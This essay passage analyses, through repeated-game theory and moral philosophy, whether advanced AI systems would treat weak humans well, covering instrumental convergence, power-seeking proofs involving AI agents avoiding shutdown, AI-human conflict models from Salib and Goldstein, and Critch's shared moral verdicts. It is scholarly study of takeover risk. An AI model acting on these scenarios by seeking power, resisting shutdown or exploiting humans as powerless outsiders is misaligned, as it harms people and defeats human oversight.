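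People in the same society may not agree on a standard. In another comment on the study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. If people choose standards that benefit them, an observer can learn little about a society's standard from one person's opinion and would need to hear from people on both sides of the bargain.

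## A weak party among strong ones

In the bargains Binmore describes, both sides have something to lose if they fail to agree. Advanced AI systems may not have anything to lose if they fail to agree with humans. Suppose several such systems share the concept of enforcement. They all understand that players punish deviations from an agreed pattern, and they reliably punish deviations themselves. Humans might still be able to infer very little about how the systems would treat them. As in the two-player folk theorem, the same threat can support many patterns, and some of them are much worse for a player who can't threaten anyone.

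### A game with two strong players

The strong players are A and B, and the weak player is W. In every round, A and B play the prisoner's dilemma with each other, with the same payoffs as before (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects). At the same time, W chooses whether to work or withdraw. If W works, it produces six units, and A and B control three each. Each strong player decides how many of its three units to keep and leaves the rest to W. If W withdraws, it gets s and the strong players get nothing from it.

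The number s represents whatever W can fall back on, such as hiding, fighting back or producing for itself. It is W's security level, because A and B could keep all six units and W would then do best by withdrawing. (With more than two players, the minmax payoff can be higher than what a player can guarantee alone, as *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (2022) notes. In this game the two are equal.)

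If A and B defect and keep everything while W withdraws, no party gains by changing its action alone. A and B get 1 each and W gets s, which are their security levels. The threat to return to this outcome forever is therefore credible, and no other threat is harsher.

Now consider norms under which A and B cooperate with each other and each keep k of their three units. A strong player earns 3 + k per round by following the norm. The most profitable deviation is to defect and keep all three units, which gives 8 once and 1 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, the norm holds if

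3 + k ≥ 8(1 − δ) + δ

or δ ≥ (5 − k)/7. W goes along with the norm as long as its income is at least s.

| Units each strong player keeps | W's income | Payoff to each strong player | Smallest δ that sustains the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.29 |

If s is 0 and δ is 0.9, all four norms are equilibria, although W is indifferent between working and withdrawing under the last. They all rely on the same enforcement scheme, in which any deviation permanently ends cooperation. An observer could understand that scheme perfectly and still not know whether W keeps everything it produces or nothing. Even if the scheme were a natural latent over all dealings between strong players, it would have the same value under all four norms. A norm that covers more kinds of agent would protect W, as Andrew Critch's argument for moral verdicts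 shared across civilizations suggests, but enforcement alone doesn't select that norm.

Protecting W is also the hardest of the four norms to sustain, because the strong players must give up the most under it. If δ were 0.5, only the two norms that leave W with 2 units or fewer would be sustainable.

### Punishing those who help

So far, A and B have needed no threats to make each other exploit W, because taking W's units raises a strong player's payoff in every round. Suppose instead that W provides a service to any strong player who leaves it all three units. The service is worth 4 to that player, and W loses nothing by providing it. A strong player now gains more by helping W than by taking from it. If A and B both helped W and cooperated with each other, they would get 7 each and W would get 6.

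A and B can still sustain a norm against helping. Under this norm, each keeps all three units, and if either helps W, both defect against each other from then on. A strong player who obeys gets 6 per round. One who defects and helps W at the same time gets 5 + 4 = 9 in that round, and 1 + 4 = 5 in every later round by continuing to trade with W. Obeying is at least as good if

6 ≥ 9(1 − δ) + 5δ

or δ ≥ 0.75. Patient strong players can therefore hold each other to a norm that is worse for all three players than the alternative.

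This threat stops working if W's service is worth more than 5. A helper would then get more than 6 per round even if the other strong player defected forever, so only W could deter the helper, by refusing to trade. Enforcement is also harder with more strong players. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) identifies the need for punishers to coordinate as the main difficulty in games with more than two players. This difficulty could weaken either a norm against helping W or a norm that protects W.

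### Cooperation "or anything else"

Evolutionary theorists reached a similar conclusion about larger groups. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modeled groups drawn at random from a population. In each round, members first choose whether to cooperate, which lowers their own payoff but benefits the whole group. They can then punish each other, which also lowers the punisher's payoff.

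Punishment creates its own free-rider problem. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, people who punish defectors provide a public good, and cooperators who don't punish also benefit from it. Even if punishing benefits the punisher enough to spread at first, it can't exceed a modest frequency.

Boyd and Richerson also considered what they called moralistic strategies. Moralists cooperate, punish anyone who doesn't, and punish anyone who fails to punish. A simplified version of their model shows why this is so powerful. In a group of n moralists, complying costs a member c and brings the group a total benefit of B, which the members share equally. Each punisher takes p from an offender. A lone member does better to comply if

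(n − 1)p > c − B/n

Suppose there are ten members, c is 1 and p is 0.5. An offender then loses 4.5 through punishment by the nine others. If complying has no effect on the group, so that B is 0, members still do better by complying because 4.5 is greater than 1. If each act of compliance lowers the group's total payoff by 5, the right-hand side rises only to 1.5, and everyone still complies. A member who fails to punish an offender also loses 4.5, so the punishment continues too. Moralists can therefore stabilize any behavior that lowers the individual's payoff, whether or not it helps the group.

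The condition doesn't include outsiders. If the norm is to harm a weak party that can't punish anyone, that party's losses don't affect whether the norm is stable.

In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow and colleagues (2015) dispute how much this explains about humans. They question whether real people punish cooperators who fail to punish others, and they consider it premature to conclude that some further process, such as cultural selection, must have selected cooperation from among many possible equilibria. They suggest that evolution may have favored a narrower kind of punishment in humans, but this doesn't show that other kinds of agent would avoid moralistic punishment.

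Some evidence suggests that people will enforce a harmful norm. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) reports experiments in which players could contribute to a common fund that lost money for both the contributor and the group. Players contributed more when they could punish each other.

### Interests that rise and fall together

An important exception to "anything else" arises with three or more players. The folk theorem then needs an extra condition, and when that condition fails, a player with no power can still be safe.

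Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 version requires full dimensionality. We can plot each possible combination of average payoffs as a point, with one axis for each player. With three players, these points must fill a solid region, not just a plane or a line. The players can then punish one player without punishing themselves, and can reward those who carry out the punishment. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) states a similar condition for games in which players see only imperfect public signals.

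*Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2023) recounts how Fudenberg and Maskin used a three-player game to show what can go wrong. Each player chooses one of two actions. Everyone gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise, so the feasible payoffs lie on a line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). Each player's security level is 0, because the other two can choose different actions.

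Yet no subgame perfect equilibrium gives anyone less than 1/4. At least two of any three players must each give the same action a probability of at least 1/2. The third player can choose that action and get at least 1/4 in that round. Let v be the lowest average payoff in any subgame perfect equilibrium, which is the same for everyone because their payoffs are always equal. Deviating for one round gives at least (1 − δ)/4 + δv. Since v must be at least this much, v ≥ 1/4.

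Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) later showed that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no player's payoffs are just a rescaled version of another's. The game with W meets both conditions, since A and B can gain at W's expense. W would be safer if a strong player's interests matched its own exactly, even if s were 0. That protection comes from what the strong player wants, so someone who knows only about enforcement can't tell whether W has it.

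### Hume's creatures and Gauthier's contract

David Hume considered W's position in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak ever to make humans feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us and they could have no property. He added that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted Europeans to think the two groups stood in this relation, and to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity.

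In the game, Hume's creatures have a security level of 0, and treating them gently and taking everything from them are both equilibria. Hume thought that men acting together were strong enough to keep women in a condition like that of the creatures, but that women could usually break up this confederacy through their influence over individual men. This resembles the case where W's service is worth more than 5, so that one strong player's threats can't stop the other from helping.

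In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier based morality on mutual advantage, arguing that rational people accept moral constraints because everyone who accepts them benefits. The theory gives a party no reason to refrain from coercing another if it could gain more that way than by cooperating. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside this morality.

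Brian Barry objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that we normally think justice still applies when power is very unequal, and matters especially then. This is a strong objection to mutual advantage as an account of justice, but it doesn't predict what powerful agents will do. Allen Buchanan (1990) argued that whether someone can contribute depends partly on which scheme of cooperation others have chosen. A person who can't read contributes little in an office but may contribute a lot on a farm. The strong can therefore organize production in a way that makes W useless, and then exclude it for that reason.

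Peter Vanderschraaf's game-theoretic reply to Gauthier, *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011), argues that mutual advantage doesn't require everyone who benefits to contribute. Those who can help the vulnerable may treat a refusal to do so as an offense and stop cooperating with anyone who commits it. Under the norm that lets W keep all six units, A and B likewise protect W to keep each other's cooperation. But the same threat could also enforce the norm against helping, so the game, like Vanderschraaf's argument, shows only that such protection is possible.

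### Measuring the constraint

Enforcement leaves open the norm toward humans, and instrumental convergence leaves open an agent's final goal. We can compare the two by how much information each provides about the variable it leaves open. If N possibilities are equally likely and the shared structure rules out all but M of them, it provides log₂(N/M) bits.

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals. Nick Bostrom made a similar case in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and named the thesis instrumental convergence. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paperclips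 could then both collect energy and computers.

The more convergent a means is (the more goals it serves), the less its use reveals about an agent's goal. If 90% of the possible goals favor acquiring resources, learning that an agent acquires them provides log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits of information about its goal, and if all of them do, it provides none.

The four norms in the game are equally likely at first, so an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about how A and B treat W. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the observer then learns that the norm is an equilibrium backed by enforcement.

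| W's security level | Norms that remain possible, by W's income | Information about the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 4 or 6 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 2, 4 or 6 | 0.42 bits |
| 3 | 4 or 6 | 1 bit |
| 5 | 6 | 2 bits |

No punishment can push W's income below its security level. If that level is 0, enforcement gives no information about which of the four norms is in force, just as a fully convergent means gives no information about final goals. If the level is 3, enforcement rules out two of the four norms and so provides one bit. More bargaining power for W can therefore rule out norms that are bad for W, but it doesn't shorten the list of final goals an AI system might have.

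These numbers depend on the list of norms and on the observer's prior, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size in the real world. More information also doesn't necessarily mean that W is treated better. If s is 0 and δ is 0.5, enforcement also provides one bit, but by ruling out the two norms that treat W best. If s is 3 and δ is 0.5, enforcement rules out all four norms, and W gets only the 3 units from withdrawing.

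### How strong is instrumental convergence?

Several researchers have tested the convergence thesis formally. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues studied agents that move between states of an environment and receive some reward in each state. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. The result covers many environments in which someone can shut the agent down.

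For example, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If every ranking of the four states is equally likely, staying on is best for three quarters of the rankings. With 99 other states it is best for 99%. Seeing the agent stay on provides 0.42 bits about its ranking in the first case and only about 0.01 bits in the second. (The theorems concern optimal behavior over a wide range of possible rewards, and training doesn't necessarily produce optimal agents or pick their goals evenly from that range.)

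J. Dmitri Gallow found weaker effects in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow supposed that an agent's desires were chosen at random and asked which choices would then be more likely to be rational. Gallow found biases toward leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires and having more choices later, but not toward the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Gallow concluded that these biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

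Christian Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* that the claim that power is a convergent goal contains some truth but may not predict much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Humans would have the lowest security level against those same agents, so convergence would be most informative about behavior where enforcement protects humans least.

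### Are instrumental goals friendlier?

Wentworth and Lorell argue that instrumental goals are more constrained than this suggests. *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025) begins with someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person doesn't care if the oven melts once the cake is done, but does care while out buying cocoa powder, because the cocoa is only a means to the cake and baking it still requires the oven. An instrumental goal therefore comes with an implicit constraint not to make the other steps much harder.

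The constraints are broader in a restaurant, where a chef bakes the cake to help the restaurant succeed. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he or she should not waste ingredients that any dish might need. Other chefs are working too, so the chef should put the eggs back where they can find them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for nearly every task. A chef who cared only about this cake might take them all, but a chef who cares about the restaurant leaves them available and even cleans a counter for someone else.

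Wentworth and Lorell then propose an AI system with no terminal goal, which they call general corrigibility. The system would avoid interfering with subgoals that are useful for most purposes anywhere in the world, and would keep its behavior predictable and easy to query. If A and B were built this way and W's needs counted, they would presumably leave W enough resources to pursue its own plans. That might rule out the two norms that leave W with 2 units or fewer, which would give one bit of constraint even with a security level of 0.

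The main difficulty is whether W's needs would count. The chefs leave each other room because they share an aim, and Wentworth and Lorell concede that the same chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. A kitchen run on these principles would have clean counters, which are useful to every chef but bad for cockroaches. One critic predicted that an agent serving only convergent subgoals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Wentworth replied that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with other agents' plans, and would leave the results available for them to use. This answers the objection if the agent respects the plans of everyone affected, but it is unclear whether it would respect the plans of the weak.

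The distinction between instrumental and terminal goals may also be less sharp than the argument needs. Richard Ngo compares values to genes in *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused*. Genes that evolved early are hard to replace because later ones depend on them, not because evolution selects them for their own sake. Similarly, a strategy that starts as a means can become hard to replace and give rise to further strategies that serve it. An AI system trained to have only instrumental goals might then end up with some that it protects at the expense of others.

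### Raising the stakes with legal rights

If humans can't rely on AI systems' goals, they can try to give the systems more to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose doing this through law. They consider AI systems that have roughly human-level abilities and goals different from ours. Today such a system would be its developer's property, so the developer would have strong reasons to shut it down or retrain it, and the system would have strong reasons to resist.

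They model this as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. If each side leaves the other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

A right not to be shut down wouldn't solve this, according to Salib and Goldstein. It benefits AI systems only by disadvantaging humans, so the systems would doubt that humans would keep honoring it. Humans who expected AI to become more powerful would also have a reason to attack early. Salib and Goldstein instead propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI system could then trade a new vaccine for computing power, for example, and a court could enforce the deal. No court could enforce an agreement not to destroy the other side, because a successful attack might leave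 no court to enforce it.

In their model, each trade gives both sides 3, far less than the 5,000 a side could gain by attacking. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than 5,000. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, since neither side wants to be caught unprepared, so they suggest that granting the rights would also help by signaling that humans intend to cooperate.

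Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each round has a probability δ of being followed by another, an open-ended series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ) on average, which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If the parties trade daily, this allows a chance of nearly 20% a year that something else ends the relationship. If they trade monthly, it allows less than 1%. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the result depends on how large each round's gains are compared with the gains from a takeover.

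The model also treats all AI systems as one player. If there were several, they could get some of the gains from trade without humans, and they might punish each other for trading with us. In the game with A, B and W, enforceable contracts could help by making W's service more valuable. The other strong player's threats would fail if the service were worth more than 5. Below that value, legal rights alone wouldn't break the norm.

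Trade also requires humans to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have something to offer long after AI systems become better than humans at every task. If an AI system's time is limited and very valuable, it may gain by leaving less valuable work to people. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the argument fails for a system powerful enough to have no such limits. They would also withhold some rights from AI systems, including rights to self-improvement, unsupervised copying and comprehensive privacy, because these could quickly change the balance of power or hide such a change.

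Even a stable peace could leave humans with little. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an equal chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. If the AI side had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% and humans only 4%. The two sides could still bargain over the 20% that war would destroy, but humans could be sure only that a deal would give them at least 4%.

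## Critch's argument for moral verdicts shared across civilizations

If AI systems understood enforcement as humans do but disagreed about what to enforce, humans could count on little more than their security level. They could hope for more if the AI systems also agreed with them on some norms. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Andrew Critch argues that very different civilizations would give the same verdict on simple moral questions, such as whether stealing is good or bad, even without contact. The two islands that settled their driving sides separately had no such basis for agreement, because left and right are equally good. Critch thinks "good" and "bad" are rarely so evenly matched.

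### A coordination game about morality

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate without communicating. In Critch's example, two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but can't settle where or when because of a communications blackout. Critch expects people to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon because they expect others to choose it too.

Critch turns moral questions into games of the same kind. Each member of a population answers "good" or "bad" with little or no communication, and it is common knowledge that all are trying to give the most common answer. The answer that most would give is the population's Schelling answer. In the cosmic version, the population includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilization. The participants share no history, so they can rely only on the question, the knowledge that everyone is trying to agree, and whatever a civilization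 has to learn to survive and grow.

A verdict of "bad" means only that something counts against an action, so stealing could be bad and still be justified in an emergency. Critch defines stealing broadly, as taking resources from an agent that is able to coordinate with others, without its permission and in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument for "bad" then goes as follows:

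- Any group with plans and resources needs some of them to stay in place. Where stealing is acceptable, everyone has to spend heavily on guarding things, so groups that condemn it tend to grow larger and make up more of the population.
- It is hard to describe a working civilization that openly considers stealing good, unless "stealing" means something else there.
- This difference is easy to notice, so participants can expect others to notice it.
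- Because everyone is trying to agree, even a slight advantage for "bad" makes it the obvious choice.

The last step can turn a small majority into a large one. Suppose 60% of civilizations would say "bad" if they answered without trying to agree. A participant who imagines eleven random others and gives the majority's answer says "bad" 75% of the time. If participants expect each other to reason this way and repeat the exercise, the share rises to 97%, and then to nearly 100%.

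The same process would push a starting share of 40% down to 25% and then 3%, so the outcome depends on where participants think the population starts. Critch gives an example in which 10% of civilizations favor "good" for a simple reason, 20% favor "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% favor "good" for a reason that is hard to understand. Participants who don't know that third reason may conclude that more civilizations favor "bad" than "good".

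They may also imagine different populations. One commenter who had lived in Paris for most of their life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. Google's Gemini suggested the Eiffel Tower when the commenter asked in English and Notre-Dame when they asked in French.

### Acausal normalcy and the cosmic host

Critch had earlier made a related argument about what he called acausal normalcy. Civilizations too far apart to affect each other might still reason about each other and adjust their behavior accordingly. Critch argued that they would do better to look for norms that such civilizations could broadly accept than to imagine trades with one particular partner. His main candidate was respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a family's fence or a national border, which others should cross only with consent.

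Reasoning about others who are reasoning about you might seem never to end. Critch's answer uses a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone upholds a certain norm, and let □x mean that x is provable. The lemma's premise is

□(□x → x) → x

In words, everyone upholds the norm if they can prove that its being provable would be enough for them to uphold it. If this premise is provable, so is x:

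1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well.
2. It follows that if x is provable, so is □x → x. In symbols, □x → □(□x → x).
3. Combining this with the premise gives □x → x.
4. We have now proved □x → x, so □(□x → x) is true, and the premise gives x.

The regress therefore stops after a few lines. But the lemma holds for any x, including a norm of exploiting the weak, so like the folk theorem, it doesn't determine which norm is selected. The argument about stealing is an attempt to explain what does.

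*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) starts from the premise that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning whatever entity or group has preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale. The host could consist of advanced civilizations elsewhere in a vast universe, the operators of a simulation we live in, a god, or superintelligent systems that humans have yet to build. This premise is stronger than Critch's, because he doesn't need to assume that any particular civilization exists.

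Bostrom describes two ways the host's members might come to share norms. They might develop similar preferences as they mature, or they might start with different preferences and coordinate, either through contact or by modeling each other's choices. The second route is closer to Critch's game. Bostrom is less definite than Critch about what the norms would be, and allows that the host's members might be in conflict.

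If there are cosmic norms, Bostrom thinks we would have both moral and prudential reasons to build AI that respects them. Such AI wouldn't necessarily favor humans. Bostrom suggests that focusing exclusively on the welfare of humans and other life on Earth may be objectionable, and that the norms might give more weight to more powerful civilizations. If 90% of civilizations wanted to protect weaker ones but the other 10% held most of the power, a verdict weighted by power could be the opposite of the majority's.

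### The verdict as a latent

We can test Critch's claim against the two conditions by taking the answers of two civilizations as the observables and the verdict as the latent. The game has one equilibrium in which everyone says "good" and another in which everyone says "bad", so the verdict identifies an equilibrium, as a convention does. But a simple argument, rather than a shared history, is supposed to select this equilibrium.

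Redundancy requires that either civilization's answer alone reveal the verdict, which is much more demanding than requiring that a verdict exist. Critch notes that a Schelling answer exists unless the population splits exactly in half, so a majority of 50.1% is enough. With a majority that small, an observer who started out thinking the two verdicts equally likely would need about a million answers to be 98% sure which was the majority view.

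Larger majorities are easier to detect. The table uses the shares from the example above and assumes that the two civilizations answer independently given the verdict, so the verdict has no mediation error. A constant has no redundancy error.

| Share of civilizations that give the majority answer | Both redundancy errors of the verdict added | Mediation error of a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.94 bits | 0.001 bits |
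| 75% | 1.62 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 97% | 0.39 bits | 0.68 bits |

The verdict does better than a constant only if slightly more than 95% of civilizations agree. A bare majority in direct opinions would not be enough, so Critch's case for a natural latent depends on civilizations reasoning repeatedly about what others will say.

Mediation requires that only the verdict link the civilizations' answers. Contact or common ancestry would violate this, as would a tendency to misunderstand the question in the same way. More subtly, an observer may not know how large the majority is, in which case two large surveys of civilizations would share information about its exact size. The verdict leaves this information out, as the majority result did for the coin flips. If the reasoning always produced near-unanimity, little of this information would remain.

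For a civilization that already finds Critch's argument about stealing convincing, the verdict is a constant, just as the side of the road people drive on is a constant for a local resident. Harder questions leave more to learn, but civilizations are less likely to agree on them. Critch's example is whether it is good or bad to punish a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man. Critch guesses that the cosmic answer is that the punishment is "bad", but the question involves concepts, such as maleness, that depend on human biology and history.

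### Insiders and outsiders

The main objection in the comments on the essay concerns a civilization that forbids stealing from its own members but willingly steals from outsiders. The commenter accepted that such a civilization might recognize "stealing is bad" as the Schelling answer, but argued that it would find the question unnatural because it combines two different acts. The commenter thought that dividing the question would produce much more natural agreement that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good.

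Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that civilizations condemn stealing from outsiders or approve of it. If they would all answer "bad" in either case when asked about stealing in general, a thousand answers still leave the observer with 1 bit of uncertainty about outsiders. Likewise, years of cooperation did not distinguish between two enforcement schemes.

Critch had anticipated part of the objection in the essay, which says that a civilization like this already condemns stealing wherever it coordinates, and could see that wider spheres of coordination would have the same norm. His reply to the commenter developed the second point by arguing that stealing between groups is stealing at the next level of organization, where the groups are members of a larger system that can benefit from trade or collapse through conflict. Critch calls a norm that helps at every level "scale-invariant",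 and he expects such norms to be common among large civilizations.

Critch also conceded that the cosmic answer to whether it is better to steal from outsiders or insiders might be "outsiders", though he was unsure because such thefts might start wars. He acknowledged too that in some human groups, the Schelling answer is that stealing from outsiders is good.

The commenter replied that larger scales differ in some ways, for example because law enforcement is harder. The commenter was also unsure whether most civilizations would actively look for arrangements that benefit everyone or just try things until something worked well enough.

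The objection defeats any inference from the undivided question to the treatment of outsiders. Critch's reply gives a separate reason to expect protection for outsiders, but the strength of that reason depends on how closely relations between groups resemble relations within them. It is most convincing for groups that can trade with each other or fight destructive wars.

### Whether humans are covered

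AI systems in a society could respect each other's property, say that stealing is bad, and still treat humans as outsiders. In the game with A, B and W, the strong players can avoid stealing from each other under all four norms, including the one that leaves W with nothing. Whether the verdict protects W therefore depends on whether it also covers stealing from W.

How well the argument from larger scales protects W depends on whether W has something to offer. In the original game, the total payoff is 12 per round under all four norms, because whatever a strong player takes is W's loss. Protecting W therefore doesn't help the three players grow as a group. In the version where W offers each strong player a service worth 4, helping W raises the total from 12 to 20, so groups that protect W should do better. This fits Critch's own test of whether a norm benefits both parties taken together.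 Humans would be more secure while they had something to contribute.

The definition of stealing leaves another gap. It covers only agents capable of mutual coordination, and Critch excludes stable predation and parasitism because everyone involved can anticipate them. If AI systems took the same large share of human output every year, the taking might not count as stealing, because people could anticipate it.

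Another commenter on the essay described terminating coding agents and reclaiming their resources "all the time". A civilization of agents aligned with one central superintelligence might see nothing wrong with this, or never think of it as a moral question. Critch asked in reply whether such a coding agent is really separate from the larger system that controls it. This reply may preserve the verdict about stealing, but protection against theft then depends on who counts as a separate agent, and a weak party may have no say in that.

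Critch also proposes verdicts that would cover humans directly, including that it is bad to irrevocably exclude humans or AIs as potential coordination partners, and bad for one civilization to destroy another. Critch gives no detailed arguments for these, partly because it would be more reassuring if humans and AIs could derive them independently.

A commenter suggested that the cosmic verdict would be in favor of exploiting beings with no power. Critch guessed that it would not be, though he was less confident about this than about stealing. He expects most beings to want a kind of insurance in case they become powerless themselves.

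The value of this insurance depends on how likely a strong party thinks that is. Suppose a party could end up as either a strong player or W in the original game, and cares only about its average payoff. It would prefer the norm that leaves W all six units over the norm that leaves W none only if its chance of becoming W were more than one in three. A party that disliked risk would prefer that norm even at a lower chance. Bostrom observes that humans would much rather be certain of having one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI system with similarly modest needs would have more reason to want the insurance than one that always wanted more.

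Even a verdict that covered humans might not change how AI systems behaved. Critch distinguishes recognizing a norm from endorsing it and from following it. He recalls communities where most people were having premarital sex but would confidently have given "bad" as the Schelling answer about it. But he argues that following widely recognizable norms makes an agent a more attractive partner. This gives an AI system another reason to follow them, though a weaker one if the system doesn't need partners.

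### Local conventions without convergence

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, question whether reasoning leads to moral agreement at all. They use the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the idea that rational agents would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people who disagree can live together. In their view, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise can hold a society together without any agreement on values.

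In their account, the content of norms varies, but the methods of learning norms and resolving conflicts can be studied in general. This resembles the division between a shared concept of enforcement and local rules. They accept that some condemnations, such as those of war crimes, are widely held, but regard them as products of history that help keep diverse societies stable.

Leibo and colleagues point out that people often still disagree after more education, information and time to think. This is evidence against convergence in people's direct opinions. It is weaker evidence against Critch's argument, because his participants are all trying to give the same answer and he also expects civilizations to keep many values of their own.

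A more serious challenge is that people can't easily tell which of their rules other societies share. Breaking a purely local rule can feel as wrong as breaking a useful one, and may bring the same punishment. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* gives the example of religious dissenters who accepted severe persecution over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. Someone trying to imagine the verdict of distant civilizations could easily mistake a local rule for a universal one.

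Critch tries to avoid this danger by asking which norms a civilization needs in order to function. But Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that people often rely on inherited practices without understanding why they work, so judgments about what a civilization needs may also be unreliable. This problem seems manageable for stealing, where the argument is short, but much worse for questions about who deserves protection.

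The two views are partly compatible. In the 2024 theory, a behavior is conventional only if people reproduce it mainly because others do, which excludes practices that spread because they work better. If civilizations condemn stealing because they couldn't plan without stable control of resources, the condemnation isn't just a convention. What counts as property, how to punish thieves and which outsiders to protect could still be conventions. Humans and AI systems would then agree that stealing is wrong, but the part of the rule that matters most to humans would still depend on local convention.

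### Evidence that would help

Researchers could test the 2024 theory of appropriateness on language-model agents. The theory defines a convention by how an agent responds when someone edits its memories of others' behavior. As a larger share of those memories shows a different action, the agent should become more likely to take that action and eventually prefer it. Researchers could give agents a history in which others approve of stealing from outsiders, then ask for a verdict. If the agents changed their answer after a few edits, that would favor the theory. If they still condemned the theft after every precedent had changed, something other than remembered precedent would have to explain the verdict, though this could still be precedent absorbed in training.

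A more direct test would be to let simulated agents with no human training data develop norms in many separate worlds, including some where outsiders can't retaliate or offer anything in trade. If most populations in those worlds still came to protect outsiders, that would support Critch's view. If protection appeared only where outsiders could retaliate or trade, bargaining power would explain it. If it varied with no such pattern, local history would be the better explanation.

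Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that 90% of such populations would condemn stealing from outsiders or that only half would. One population's verdict leaves 0.85 bits of uncertainty about which is true, while ten verdicts leave 0.24 bits. This calculation assumes that the populations are independent. Language models trained on much the same human writing are not independent, and neither are human societies with a common ancestry.
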